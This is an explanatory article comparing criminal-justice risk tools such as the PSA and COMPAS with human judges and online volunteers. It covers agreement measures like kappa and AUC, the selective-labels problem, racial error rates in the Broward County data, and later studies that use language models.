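# Where Algorithmic Risk Scores and Human Judges Agree and Disagree in Criminal Justice

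## Risk scores, human decisions and how their agreement is measured

A criminal justice risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to be arrested again or to miss a court date. A fixed rule computes the score from recorded facts, mainly age, criminal history and the current charge. Courts, prisons, probation services and some police forces use these scores, especially in the United States. Officials consider the score alongside whatever else they know about the case and make the final decision.

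Officials' decisions often differ from what risk scores suggest. A judge may detain a defendant with a low score or release one with a high score. The judge may have known something the score left out, or may have misread the case. The judge may also have ranked the defendant exactly as the tool did but applied a stricter threshold, or had a goal other than preventing another arrest. Counting disagreements cannot distinguish these explanations, so researchers rely on a few measures and distinctions, several borrowed from medicine and psychology.

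### What goes into a score

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a convenient example because its formula is public. Courts use it when deciding whether to release people before trial. The researchers Marie VanNostrand and Christopher Lowenkamp completed it in 2013 under contract to the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a US philanthropy. The PSA gives each defendant separate scores from 1 to 6 for missing court and for a new arrest, plus a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest. The foundation's own description, *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), gives the points behind the new-arrest score.

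| Recorded fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Age 22 or younger at arrest | 2 |
| Another charge pending at the time of the offence | 3 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | 1 |
| Prior felony conviction | 1 |
| Prior violent convictions | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 1 for one, 2 for two or more |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | 2 |

A 21-year-old with another charge pending, one earlier misdemeanor conviction and one missed hearing last year gets 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 7 points out of a possible 13. A 40-year-old with the same record gets 5. A conversion table then turns the total into a score from 1 to 6. The current charge adds no points to this total, and whether it is violent affects only the violence flag.

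The developers set the points by fitting a logistic regression, which estimates how much each fact multiplies the odds of the outcome, and rounding those multipliers. A Stanford Law School fact sheet (2019) quotes Lowenkamp as saying that rounding made scoring easier and gave the tool a better chance of carrying over to new places. The developers also tested facts that staff can learn only by interviewing the defendant. These did not improve the predictions, and the PSA leaves out employment, housing, drug use and mental health. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), the project that now supports the tool, has since prohibited hand scoring to avoid human error (*PSA Requirements*, 2022).

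Most tools in use work in much this way. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk assessment and judicial decisions, most of it American, and found that old actuarial formulas still dominate. COMPAS, which the company Equivant sells, comes with little documentation, but researchers who tried to reconstruct it arrived at something close to a weighted sum. The LSI-R, a tool for sentencing and probation that dates from the 1990s, grew out of clinical psychology and criminology, and in that tradition researchers choose the form of the rule from theory and earlier findings. The one machine-learned tool that the two reviewers could identify in real use belonged to Pennsylvania's parole board. It was a random forest, a method that pools the answers of many decision trees. (Police in Durham, England, have used another.)

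This is partly because machine learning helps most with images, sound and text, which have very many inputs and complex patterns among them, while a defendant's record contains only a handful of facts. Simulations comparing machine learning with the older formulas on such records have had mixed results. Machine-learned models are also harder to inspect, which may discourage courts from using them.

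The US Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Risk Assessment Landscape* lists six stages at which officials encounter risk scores: pretrial release, jail programmes, prison programmes, discretionary release, parole supervision and probation supervision. Several tools may be available for a single stage. For example, the Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release* page offers validation studies of four pretrial tools: the PSA, an Ohio tool and two versions of a Virginia tool.

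Each locality turns PSA scores into recommendations through its own Release Conditions Matrix, a grid that pairs scores with conditions of release such as supervision (APPR, *How the PSA Works*). The same score can therefore lead to different conditions in different places, as Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025) note in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, a study of the PSA in New Mexico. A judge who departs from a recommendation may accept the estimate of risk and disagree only with the local grid.

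### Three comparisons

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi model the tool and the human as forecasting the same outcome *Y*, such as a rearrest or a missed court date, from different information. The tool's forecast, *f*(*X*), depends only on the recorded facts *X*. The human forecast, *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*), also depends on private information *U*, which the person has but the tool does not use, and on noise *ε*, meaning cues that attract attention but predict little or nothing. Their examples of private information are expressions of remorse and a gang tattoo, and their examples of noise are demeanour and fatigue. The two are harder to separate in practice than in the notation, since remorse and demeanour must look much alike from the bench, and only data on outcomes could show whether a given cue predicts anything.

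The functions differ as well as the inputs. A formula gives the same fact the same weight every time. People's judgement may be simpler than they believe. In a bail experiment by Dhami and Ayton, described in the review, a rule with only two factors best fit the decisions of 75.5% of participants. The last part of the scheme is the decision *D*, which is what an official orders and may depend on more than a forecast.

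Some studies compare a tool's forecasts with human forecasts. Researchers show people the facts that the tool uses and ask whether the defendant will be rearrested within a given period. This removes the influence of private information and of aims other than prediction, so the studies give a fairly pure contrast between *f* and *g*. They are less realistic, however, because a volunteer who reads a tidy list of relevant facts has an easier task than a judge with police reports, victim statements and a defendant in the room.

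Other studies compare the tool's scores with decisions that judges made without them. Researchers compute the scores afterwards and work out who would have been released based on them. The judges were making real decisions with real consequences, and they could use information that the tool lacks. But treating a detention order as a forecast assumes that the judge cared only about the outcome that the tool estimates.

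In the remaining studies, the official saw the score before deciding. A decision that departs from the tool's recommendation is then an override, harsh if it is stricter and lenient if it is milder. Agreement is harder to interpret in these studies because a judge may have followed the recommendation or reached the same view independently. Only a comparison with similar cases in which the judge had no score can distinguish the two. Faddoul, Ruhrmann and Lee (2020), in *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool*, note that a judge who receives the PSA still has everything judges had before it, from professional experience to qualitative impressions. In a survey they cite, 18% of judges rated one factor the PSA does not score, the presence of a defendant's family, friends or caseworker, as extremely or very important to the release decision.

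The review divides the research a little differently, into how well tools predict, how they compare with people, and what happens once people receive them. It warns that answering one question does not settle the next, which applies to both divisions. A tool can predict well and still do no better than judges. It can also outperform judges in studies but change nothing in court because judges disregard it.

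### Raw agreement and kappa

All three comparisons usually start from the same small table. For example, a tool and a judge might each sort 100 defendants into high risk and low risk. Each flags 10 as high risk, and 2 defendants appear in both groups of 10.

| | Judge: high | Judge: low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tool: high** | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| **Tool: low** | 8 | 82 | 90 |
| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

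Raw agreement is the share of cases in which the score and the judge give the same answer, here (2 + 82)/100, or 84%. Suppose that in another court the score and the judge each flag 50 people, and 42 of those people are flagged by both.

| | Judge: high | Judge: low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tool: high** | 42 | 8 | 50 |
| **Tool: low** | 8 | 42 | 50 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Raw agreement is again 84%, but the score and the judge agree on most of the high-risk defendants in the second court and on almost none in the first.

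Cohen's kappa is the usual correction. It asks how much agreement the two sides would reach if each kept its overall rate of flagging but chose people with no regard to the other. In the first court both would flag the same person 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of the time and both would pass over the same person 0.90 × 0.90 = 81% of the time, so the expected agreement is 82%. In the second court it is 0.50 × 0.50 twice over, or 50%. Kappa is the agreement gained beyond that level, as a share of the most that anyone could gain:

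kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

For the first court this gives (0.84 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.11, and for the second (0.84 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.68. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the two sides agree as often as expected by chance, and a negative value means they agree less often than that.

Real data produce gaps just as wide. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) uses two vets' judgments of whether 60 dogs' left eyes were sound enough for breeding. The vets agreed on 88% of the dogs, but kappa was only 0.18 because nearly every dog passed. When the researchers rearranged the agreed cases so that passes and failures were about equal, keeping the number of disagreements the same, kappa rose to 0.77. They recommend also calculating agreement separately for each category.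 For the high-risk category, this is twice the number of defendants flagged by both sides, divided by the total number of flags from the two sides. In the first invented court, agreement is 4/20, or 20%, for the high-risk category and 91% for the low-risk category. In the second, it is 84% for both.

Kappa can also be read more intuitively as the share of cases in which the judge copies the tool's answer, assuming the judge otherwise answers independently at the usual rate. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* for the case where both sides have the same overall rates. On this reading, the judge copies the tool in 11% of cases in the first court and 68% in the second. In most studies this copying is hypothetical, but some judges who have the score in front of them may actually copy it.

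*Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* criticizes kappa's chance correction for treating raters as if they were always guessing, which is a poor model of people who know their work. If 82 of 100 defendants are low risk and both sides can see it, kappa discounts almost all of that agreement. The verbal labels often attached to kappa values are even less trustworthy. Kowalska and colleagues call the boundaries between them somewhat arbitrary, and their own kappa of 0.18 counts as "slight" agreement on one published scale and "poor" on two others. Small samples also make kappa imprecise. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval still spanned about 0.2 with 400 cases, wide enough to obscure many of the differences a researcher might want to report. The safest practice is to print the four cells of the two-by-two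 table, since readers can calculate everything else from them.

### Strictness and ranking

A tool and a judge can rank defendants by risk in the same order and still disagree about whom to flag, because they may set different cutoffs. Suppose they rank 100 defendants identically, but the tool flags the 20 riskiest and the judge flags the 40 riskiest. They agree on the 20 whom both flag and the 60 whom neither flags, but disagree on the remaining 20, which is 20% of the defendants.

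If the tool and the judge instead flag 30 defendants each, 20 of them the same people, raw agreement is still 80%. The tool alone flags 10 defendants, and the judge alone flags another 10. The two are now equally strict and differ only in how they rank defendants. Kappa changes little, from 0.55 in the earlier case, where the rankings were the same, to 0.52 here.

The off-diagonal cells, which count the people flagged by only the tool or only the judge, can separate disagreement about strictness from disagreement about ranking. The difference between the tool's total flags and the judge's is the number of disagreements that their difference in strictness makes unavoidable. The remaining disagreements are split evenly between people only the tool flags and people only the judge flags, and these are disagreements about ranking.

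*Examining Adherence to the Public Safety Assessment and Release Conditions Matrix* (Bechtel, Grodensky and colleagues, 2024) covers 8,486 cases from 2017 and 2018 in a county in the southeastern United States. In each case, a pretrial officer scored the defendant on the PSA and then made a recommendation to the judge. The matrix has no option to detain, so recommendations to detain were the officers' own. The table below therefore compares judges with officers who had used the tool, and only indirectly with the tool itself.

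| | Judge detained | Judge released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Officer recommended detention** | 2,984 | 3,635 | 6,619 |
| **Officer recommended release** | 352 | 1,515 | 1,867 |
| **Total** | 3,336 | 5,150 | 8,486 |

Officers and judges agreed in 53% of cases, and kappa, calculated from the cell counts, was 0.16. Most of the disagreement came from the difference in their overall detention rates. The officers wanted to detain 78% of defendants and the judges detained 39%, so 3,283 of the 3,987 disagreements would have occurred whichever defendants the judges detained. With rates that far apart, kappa could not have exceeded 0.31. Klein and colleagues note more generally that kappa can never be high when two sides' overall rates differ substantially.

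The judges and officers shared a rough sense of who was riskier, but they held very different views on how much risk justifies detention. Judges detained 45% of the people whom officers wanted detained and 19% of those whom officers wanted released. If the judges had chosen their 3,336 detainees without regard to the officers' recommendations, about 734 would have been people the officers wanted released. The actual number was 352.

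Studies that collect numerical estimates from people, rather than only yes-or-no answers, can use correlation to measure directly how similarly people and the tool rank defendants. Correlation is 1 when two sets of numbers rise together in a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. It does not measure differences in strictness, so a judge who puts every defendant's risk exactly 20 percentage points above the tool's figure has a perfect correlation with the tool but never gives the same number. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) leave correlation out of their study, *Beyond accuracy*, as unsuitable for measuring agreement. They are right about agreement as a whole, but correlation is still useful for comparing rankings alone.

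### Cut-offs, errors and base rates

A cut-off is the score at or above which a defendant is flagged as high risk, and somebody has to choose it. Severson and colleagues followed 10,872 felony cases in New Mexico, and the share of defendants with a new arrest or charge before trial rose from 8% at a new-arrest score of 1 to about 40% at a score of 6. The table applies four different cut-offs to their counts to show the effect of the choice. A false positive is a defendant at or above the cut-off who had no new arrest or charge before trial, and a false negative is a defendant below it who had one.

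| Cut-off | People flagged | False positives | False negatives | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or higher | 3,579 (33%) | about 2,430 | about 970 | 69% |
| 5 or higher | 1,639 (15%) | about 1,030 | about 1,510 | 77% |
| 6 only | 772 (7%) | about 460 | about 1,810 | 79% |
| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 | about 2,120 | 80% |

If two officials trusted this score completely, but one used a cut-off of 4 and the other a cut-off of 5, they would disagree about 1,940 people, or 18% of the total, even though neither was mistaken about risk. The lower cut-off produces about 540 fewer false negatives and about 1,400 more false positives. Whether that is better depends on how one weighs a crime against a needless detention, which is why Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice normative. They suggest that some differences between lenient and strict judges can also be read as preferences for one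 kind of error over the other.

The rule in the last row of the table, which flags nobody, makes the most correct forecasts but is useless. It is accurate because of the base rate, the share of all defendants who have the outcome, which here is about 20%. When an outcome is uncommon, predicting that it will never happen is usually correct. A claim that a tool or a judge is right 80% of the time therefore means little without the base rate.

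Researchers use the area under the curve (AUC), which does not depend on the cut-off or the base rate. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who was rearrested has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who was not, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For the PSA in New Mexico, Severson and colleagues report AUCs of 0.713 for missed court dates, 0.678 for new arrests or charges and 0.584 for the violence flag.

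Those figures are typical. In the systematic reviews that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi bring together, AUCs for six pretrial tools run from 0.64 to 0.73. For nine tools used at sentencing, they run from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies with more than 500 people, and from 0.42 (worse than guessing) to 0.82 when small studies are included. A common convention in the field rates anything above 0.71 as good to excellent. But a tool with an AUC of 0.71 still ranks the wrong person as riskier in nearly three pairs out of ten, so there is plenty of room for a well-informed human to disagree with it and be right, and as much room for a human to disagree and be wrong.

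The AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people by risk, so a tool can have a respectable AUC even if its scores mean different things in different places. In the data behind the original PSA, 40% of people with the top score for missing court did miss it, according to the Stanford fact sheet, compared with 51.5% in New Mexico. For new arrests, the rate was higher in the original data, at 55%, than in New Mexico, at 40%. The match between predicted and actual rates is called calibration, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi complain that very few validation studies report it. A judge who learned what a 6 means in one state could badly misjudge the risk it represents in another.

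### Equal accuracy, different people

A tool and a person can have similar accuracy and still disagree about many defendants. Suppose each is right about 65 of 100 defendants. They could agree on anywhere from 30 to 100 of them, depending on how many errors they share. With only two possible answers, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. If they are wrong about the same 35 people, they agree on all 100. If they share no errors, they disagree on 35 + 35 = 70 and agree on the other 30.

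If a tool and a judge are each 65% accurate and their errors are independent, they should agree on (0.65 × 0.65) + (0.35 × 0.35) = 54.5% of cases. Geirhos and colleagues use this formula as the baseline in their method for comparing people with image-recognition software. They apply kappa to whether each answer is correct, whereas most studies of courts apply it to the answers themselves, and the two versions can give very different values. If the tool and the judge each flag 20% of defendants and agree on 70% of cases, kappa is 0.34 when applied to correctness and 0.06 when applied to the answers. Readers therefore can't interpret a kappa in such a study without knowing which version it is.

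Agreement between a judge and a tool is also only limited evidence that they weigh the same facts in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting algorithms that use different methods but always produce the same list. Similarly, a judge who looks only at the prosecutor's request could agree with a formula built on criminal history simply because prosecutors look at criminal history.

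### Who turned out to be right

Many of the defendants over whom a tool and a judge disagree are held in jail, where they cannot miss a court date or commit a burglary. Researchers can therefore observe conduct on release only for defendants whom a judge released. They call this the selective labels problem.

Later events can show whether a judge was right to release a defendant whom the tool rated high risk, but not whether a judge was right to detain one whom it rated low risk. In the southeastern county, the 3,635 people whom judges released against the officers' advice could be followed up, but the 352 whom judges detained against advice could not.

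It is risky to assume how often detained defendants would have been rearrested if released. Imagine 100 defendants with the same score and the same recorded facts, of whom a judge detains 40 and releases 60. Police later rearrest 12 of the 60, or 20%. The rate for the other 40 might have been different, because the judge had some unrecorded reason for detaining them. If they had threatened a witness, half might have been rearrested. If they had only slouched in court, the rate might still have been 20%. The records are consistent with both possibilities, so a researcher who fills in 20% is assuming that the judge's private information did not help predict rearrest. Some studies make this assumption explicitly. Others use the fact that similar defendants are assigned by chance to stricter or more lenient judges, an approach best known from research on New York City bail.

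The same problem affects how the tools are built. The PSA's developers started with 1.5 million records, but APPR reports that only about half were usable, because in the rest the person had been in detention or the data were incomplete. The New Mexico study was likewise designed to measure outcomes only among people who had been released. A formula built this way describes the kind of defendant judges have been willing to release. Its accuracy for other defendants is partly guesswork, and the error could be largest for those with long records, because the few of them who were released may have had something unusual in their favour.

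Even for people on release, the records are an imperfect measure of new crime. The Arnold Foundation's 2016 description called the PSA's second outcome "new criminal activity". APPR now calls it "new criminal arrest", which is closer to what the data record. Much crime never leads to an arrest, and some arrests follow no crime. Arrests also depend on where police patrol and how many officers there are, so a person in a heavily policed neighbourhood can have a higher measured risk than someone elsewhere who behaves in the same way. Judging predictions against arrests therefore counts some correct predictions of offending as errors and gives undue credit for predicting policing. Studies also define the outcome differently. Bechtel and colleagues counted only arrests for offences that can carry a sentence of incarceration, while Severson and colleagues counted any new arrest or criminal charge.

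Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in missed court dates, which depend less on police resources. Courts still have some influence over how many are counted, because the PSA's definition of a failure to appear requires both a missed hearing and a warrant or similar response from the court. If a judge overlooks a late arrival, no failure is recorded.

A judge may not have been trying to forecast anything. Sentences normally serve retribution and deterrence as well as reflecting risk, and a judge may give a young defendant a milder sentence while fully expecting him to reoffend. Economists call this the omitted payoff problem, because the comparison leaves out some of the judge's aims. The problem is smallest where the law tells judges to consider only flight or rearrest, as in some bail decisions. It is largest at sentencing, where a judge who seems to have forecast badly may have forecast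 accurately and chosen to give other aims more weight.

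## COMPAS and online volunteers in Broward County, Florida

*The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College, compared COMPAS's predictions with those of people recruited online. Dressel had done the research for her undergraduate thesis. Two years earlier, the news organisation ProPublica had reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. In the dispute that followed, Dressel noticed an assumption that the tool predicted better than people do. She says in Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018) that she could find no research proving it. The participants' answers in her study did not affect whether anyone was jailed or released.

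### The Broward records

The defendants came from a file that ProPublica had built for its own investigation and described in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Through a public records request, ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had scored in 2013 and 2014. It kept the 11,757 scored before trial, the stage at which the county mainly used COMPAS, and matched them to court and jail records by name and date of birth. In a random check of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong. ProPublica defined rearrest as a jail booking for a new offence, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing court, and most of its analysis counted only bookings within two years of the score.

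COMPAS scores people from 1 to 10 and labels scores of 1 to 4 as low. The table below applies a cut-off of 5 to the 7,214 people with two years of follow-up.

| | No new arrest | New arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **COMPAS 5 or higher** | 1,282 | 2,035 | 3,317 |
| **COMPAS 4 or lower** | 2,681 | 1,216 | 3,897 |
| **Total** | 3,963 | 3,251 | 7,214 |

COMPAS correctly predicted the outcome for 65% of these defendants. Since 45% of them were arrested again, predicting no new arrest for anyone would have been correct 55% of the time. ProPublica's headline figure of 61% is the share of defendants flagged by COMPAS as likely to reoffend who had a new arrest.

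Every defendant in this group has a recorded outcome, which is rare in comparisons of risk tools with people. Researchers can therefore check which prediction was right both when only COMPAS predicted reoffending and when only the volunteers did. The selective labels problem remains mainly because ProPublica had to drop people without two years of follow-up when it assembled the file.

### Four hundred people on Mechanical Turk

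Dressel and Farid drew 1,000 defendants from the file and recruited 400 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The participants were not judges, and the researchers did not ask about any experience in criminal justice. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 defendants and predicted, yes or no, whether each would commit another crime within two years. Twenty participants assessed each defendant, for a total of 20,000 predictions.

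Each description gave seven facts about the defendant: sex, age, the current charge, whether it was a felony or a misdemeanor, the number of adult prior offences, and the numbers of juvenile felony and juvenile misdemeanor charges. After each answer, participants learned whether they were right and saw their accuracy so far. They earned $1, plus a $5 bonus if their accuracy was above 65%. A new group then judged the same defendants with race added to the description.

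Individual participants were right about 62% of the time on average. When Dressel and Farid took the majority view of the 20 people who had judged each defendant, accuracy rose to 67.0%. COMPAS was 65.2% accurate, and the difference was not statistically significant. When participants were shown the defendant's race, the majority view was 66.5% accurate.

COMPAS had less of an information advantage over the participants than the Dartmouth announcement, *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), suggested. The announcement emphasized that COMPAS collects 137 pieces of information while the participants had seven, but Equivant replied that only six of the 137 are used in the forecast, according to a Wired article reposted by the AI Incident Database. Dressel and Farid themselves matched COMPAS with a formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions.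 If those two facts provide nearly all the useful information in these records, it is not very surprising that the tool and the crowd tied.

### Whom they disagreed about

The volunteers' majority view and COMPAS were about equally accurate, but they gave different answers for 308 of the 1,000 defendants (they agreed on 69.2%). *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (Tan, Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) examined that disagreement using the same volunteers' answers.

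They first needed a human score to set beside the COMPAS score. For each defendant they counted how many of the 20 participants had forecast a new crime and divided by two:

human score = (number of yes votes) / 2

Fourteen yes votes out of twenty give a score of 7. Tan and colleagues describe the scale as running from 1 to 10, like that of COMPAS, although a defendant with no yes votes would get 0. They calculated separate scores for participants who knew the defendant's race and those who did not. For both of these scores and the COMPAS score, they used a cut-off of 5, where accuracy and error rates were roughly equal. Ten yes votes meet the cut-off, so a tie counts as a forecast of rearrest.

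On average, 80% of the people judging the same defendant gave the same answer. The two human scores had a correlation of 0.93 with each other, but only 0.52 (race hidden) and 0.53 (race shown) with COMPAS. Because two separate groups of volunteers ranked the defendants so similarly, careless answers or the chance selection of 20 people for each case can't explain the gap between their scores and COMPAS's.

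With both scores cut at 5, each defendant falls into one of four groups.

| | People right | People wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **COMPAS right** | 49.0% | 16.2% |
| **COMPAS wrong** | 15.9% | 18.9% |

Raw agreement is 49.0 + 18.9 = 67.9%, slightly below Dressel and Farid's figure. The treatment of tied votes may be the reason. COMPAS is right about 49.0 + 16.2 = 65.2% of defendants and the people about 49.0 + 15.9 = 64.9%. If their errors were independent, they would agree on (0.652 × 0.649) + (0.348 × 0.351) = 54.5% of cases. Kappa for shared errors is then

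(0.679 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545) = 0.29

COMPAS and the volunteers both made wrong predictions for 19% of defendants, more than the 12% expected if their errors were independent.

Where they disagreed, neither deserved more trust. COMPAS was right in 16.2 of every 32.1 disagreements, or 50.5%, and the people in the other 49.5%. Dressel and Farid's own totals imply a split of 53% to 47% in the people's favour, which is still close to a coin toss. Agreement, on the other hand, did carry information: when the crowd and COMPAS gave the same answer, it was right 72% of the time. (The exact number of disagreements is uncertain. Tan and colleagues give it as 32% of the data in one place and as 340 defendants in another, and their breakdown by race adds up to 314.)

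Little of the disagreement arose because the volunteers flagged more defendants than COMPAS did. Of the defendants who had a new arrest, the volunteers flagged 68% and COMPAS 62%. Of the others, the volunteers correctly cleared 64% and COMPAS 69%. Those rates imply that the volunteers flagged about 51% of all defendants and COMPAS about 46%. That gap makes only about 50 of the roughly 320 disagreements unavoidable, and the rest come from ranking defendants differently. Given the same flag rates, kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is about 0.36 for the yes-or-no predictions.

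### What drove each score

To find out which facts the two sides relied on, Tan and colleagues fitted additive models to the scores. Such a model treats a score as a sum of separate curves, one for each fact:

score ≈ baseline + *f*₁(priors) + *f*₂(age) + *f*₃(charge degree) + …

Each curve shows how much one fact raises or lowers the score when the others are held fixed. All three models used the seven facts in the descriptions plus race as inputs.

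The number of prior offences had the largest effect on COMPAS scores and on both sets of human scores. Age came second and had a similar effect on all three. The volunteers gave more weight than COMPAS did to prior offences and to charge degree (whether the current charge was a felony or a misdemeanor). The human and COMPAS scores therefore depended mostly on the same factors, weighted somewhat differently, which is consistent with a correlation of about 0.5.

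ProPublica had named age as the strongest predictor of a higher COMPAS score, which seems to contradict this largely because its regression measured age and prior offences in different units. Being under 25 added 1.31 to the log-odds of a score above the low band, and each prior offence added 0.27. Five priors therefore counted for about as much as being under 25, and some defendants had many more than five.

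The models describe the scores but do not show how anyone reasoned. Tan and colleagues then sorted the defendants into eight groups by the two forecasts and the outcome, and used clustering and a decision tree to look for patterns in the groups.

### Race

Telling participants a defendant's race changed their forecasts very little. Tan and colleagues modelled the difference between the human scores given with and without race, and their model split defendants first by race. White defendants scored 0.16 points lower when participants knew their race, and Black defendants and those of other races scored 0.14 points higher. Two votes make one point, so this is a shift of about a third of one vote in 20. Some of it may be chance, because different people took part in the two conditions. The trees that modelled the gap between COMPAS and the human scores split on priors and age, not race.

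Errors still differed by race, and hiding race did not prevent it. These rates follow from the accuracies that Tan and colleagues report.

| | COMPAS | People, race hidden | People, race shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants wrongly flagged | 39% | 45% | 41% |
| White defendants wrongly flagged | 31% | 25% | 32% |
| Black defendants wrongly cleared | 26% | 26% | 30% |
| White defendants wrongly cleared | 40% | 50% | 41% |

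The first two rows are shares of the defendants with no new arrest, and the last two are shares of those with one. Both COMPAS and the volunteers erred towards flagging Black defendants and clearing white ones. Among defendants with a new arrest, they agreed on the correct prediction more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Among those with no new arrest, they did so more often for white defendants.

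The sources consistently show that Black defendants were wrongly flagged more often than white defendants, but they differ on the size of the gap. In ProPublica's full file, COMPAS wrongly flagged 45% of Black and 23% of white defendants who had no new arrest. Pacific Standard's *Does Big Data Belong in Courtrooms?* gives rates close to 40% and below 30%, respectively, for both COMPAS and the participants. In the table, Black defendants' scores rose slightly when participants knew their race, yet the share wrongly flagged fell from 45% to 41%. Differences of a few points are probably not meaningful in groups this small.

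A forecaster who never learns a defendant's race can still produce this pattern, because criminal records and rearrest rates both differ by race. In ProPublica's file, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were rearrested. If flagged defendants in both groups are equally likely to be rearrested, a gap that wide makes the error rates differ. In *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues make this argument and criticize the Dartmouth study for treating unequal error rates as evidence of bias without resolving the issue. Their argument shows that the gap in error rates need not come from prejudice in the forecaster, but it does not establish how much of the difference in arrests comes from policing.

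### An easier task than a judge's

The rejoinder, published in *Federal Probation* in September 2018, mainly disputed the claim of equal accuracy. Several of its authors had spent their careers on risk assessment, and Lowenkamp had helped develop the PSA, but they state that none of them had ties to COMPAS or its maker.

Holsinger and colleagues object that the experiment gave participants an advantage over judges. Nearly every fact in the descriptions is a known predictor of rearrest, while a judge has to find those facts among victim statements, family circumstances and much else. The feedback after each answer also amounted to training, which judges rarely get. Holsinger and colleagues would have liked the participants to be tested again on new cases without feedback.

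They also doubt that the participants were really laypeople, because the task was advertised as "Predicting Crime" and may have attracted people interested in the subject. They suggest that some might even have looked up the predictors of crime to earn the $5 bonus. This is speculation, but Dressel and Farid could have asked participants about their backgrounds and didn't.

Single participants were slightly less accurate than COMPAS (62% compared with 65%), a statistically significant difference. Only the majority vote of 20 participants matched COMPAS. Because a bail hearing has one judge, the single-participant result is the closer comparison for a courtroom, although a judge may well be better at this than a typical Mechanical Turk worker.

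Holsinger and colleagues also criticize the study for overlooking decades of research in which formulas beat human judgement. That research is less decisive for recidivism than they imply. Tan and colleagues cite a review of 136 studies of health and behaviour, in which formulas were on average 10% more accurate than people. The three recidivism studies in the review that measured accuracy found formulas and people about equally accurate.

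### The 2020 replication

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) tested several of these objections in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*. They recruited 645 Mechanical Turk participants, who made 50 forecasts each, or 32,250 in total. Participants gave each forecast as a probability on a 30-point scale, which left out 50% so that every answer could also count as a yes or a no. The researchers randomly assigned which participants received feedback.

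The study used four datasets. Two came from Broward County, one with any rearrest as the outcome and the other with violent rearrest only. The other two covered people scored on the LSI-R in a midwestern and a southwestern state, with base rates of 29% and 9%. The table gives the accuracy figures for Broward.

| Outcome | Base rate | People, with feedback | People, no feedback | COMPAS | Flag nobody |
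|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any rearrest | 48% | 64% | 62% | 65% | 52% |
| Violent rearrest | 11% | 83% | 60% | 89% | 89% |

The first row reproduces the 2018 result, which holds up fairly well even without feedback. A logistic regression that Lin and colleagues fitted to the same facts reached 68%. In the second row, the people fall far behind. They overestimated the risk even though they had been told the base rate repeatedly, and feedback corrected only part of the error. The people also trailed the tools in both LSI-R datasets.

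Much of that failure came from participants overestimating a rare outcome and so flagging too many people. The 89% accuracy of COMPAS is not impressive either, since flagging nobody would have done at least as well. Ranking defendants by risk is a fairer test here, and Lin and colleagues examined it most closely in the LSI-R data. Some participants saw only the basic facts, while others also saw ten more risk factors, such as employment and drug use.

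With the basic facts, people ranked defendants about as well as a regression given the same information. Additional facts improved the regression's ranking but hardly improved the people's. In the southwestern data, the half of cases that participants given the additional facts considered riskiest contained 58% of those who returned to prison or jail. A random half would contain 50%. The riskiest half contained 74% when ranked by the LSI-R and 80% when ranked by the regression. The gap was narrower in the midwestern data, with 57% for the participants, 62% for the LSI-R and 66% for the regression.

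More information did not help these participants, even though every added fact was relevant and none contradicted another. This gives some reason to doubt that a human's private information will make up for a cruder method. However, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi criticise laboratory studies for presenting information this tidily. The participants were untrained and worked through 50 cases for a small payment. A judge who has learned what to look for might use the extra facts better, and Lin and colleagues did not test any judges. Scientific American reported at the time that Dressel and Farid's side contested the new results.

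### Later uses and language models

Researchers were still using the 2018 answers in 2026. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) combines the 20,000 forecasts made without information about race with a regression that uses only age and adult priors. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which new participants saw COMPAS cases beside a photograph of a face and granted or denied parole. The researchers counted a denial as correct if the defendant later reoffended, which treats a decision as a forecast. The photographs came from a separate public dataset, so they could only add noise.

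The closest tests of language models use defendants from outside the Broward data. In *AgenticSimLaw* (2026), several models act out a juvenile court and debate whether a young adult will be rearrested within three years. The records come from a long-running survey with more social and economic detail than the Broward file. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) used gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to predict which defendants in a sentencing experiment were most likely to reoffend. Like the Turk participants, the model relied on past arrests and convictions. But criminal history did not predict reoffending in that experiment, and the model's forecasts added nothing to the recorded facts.

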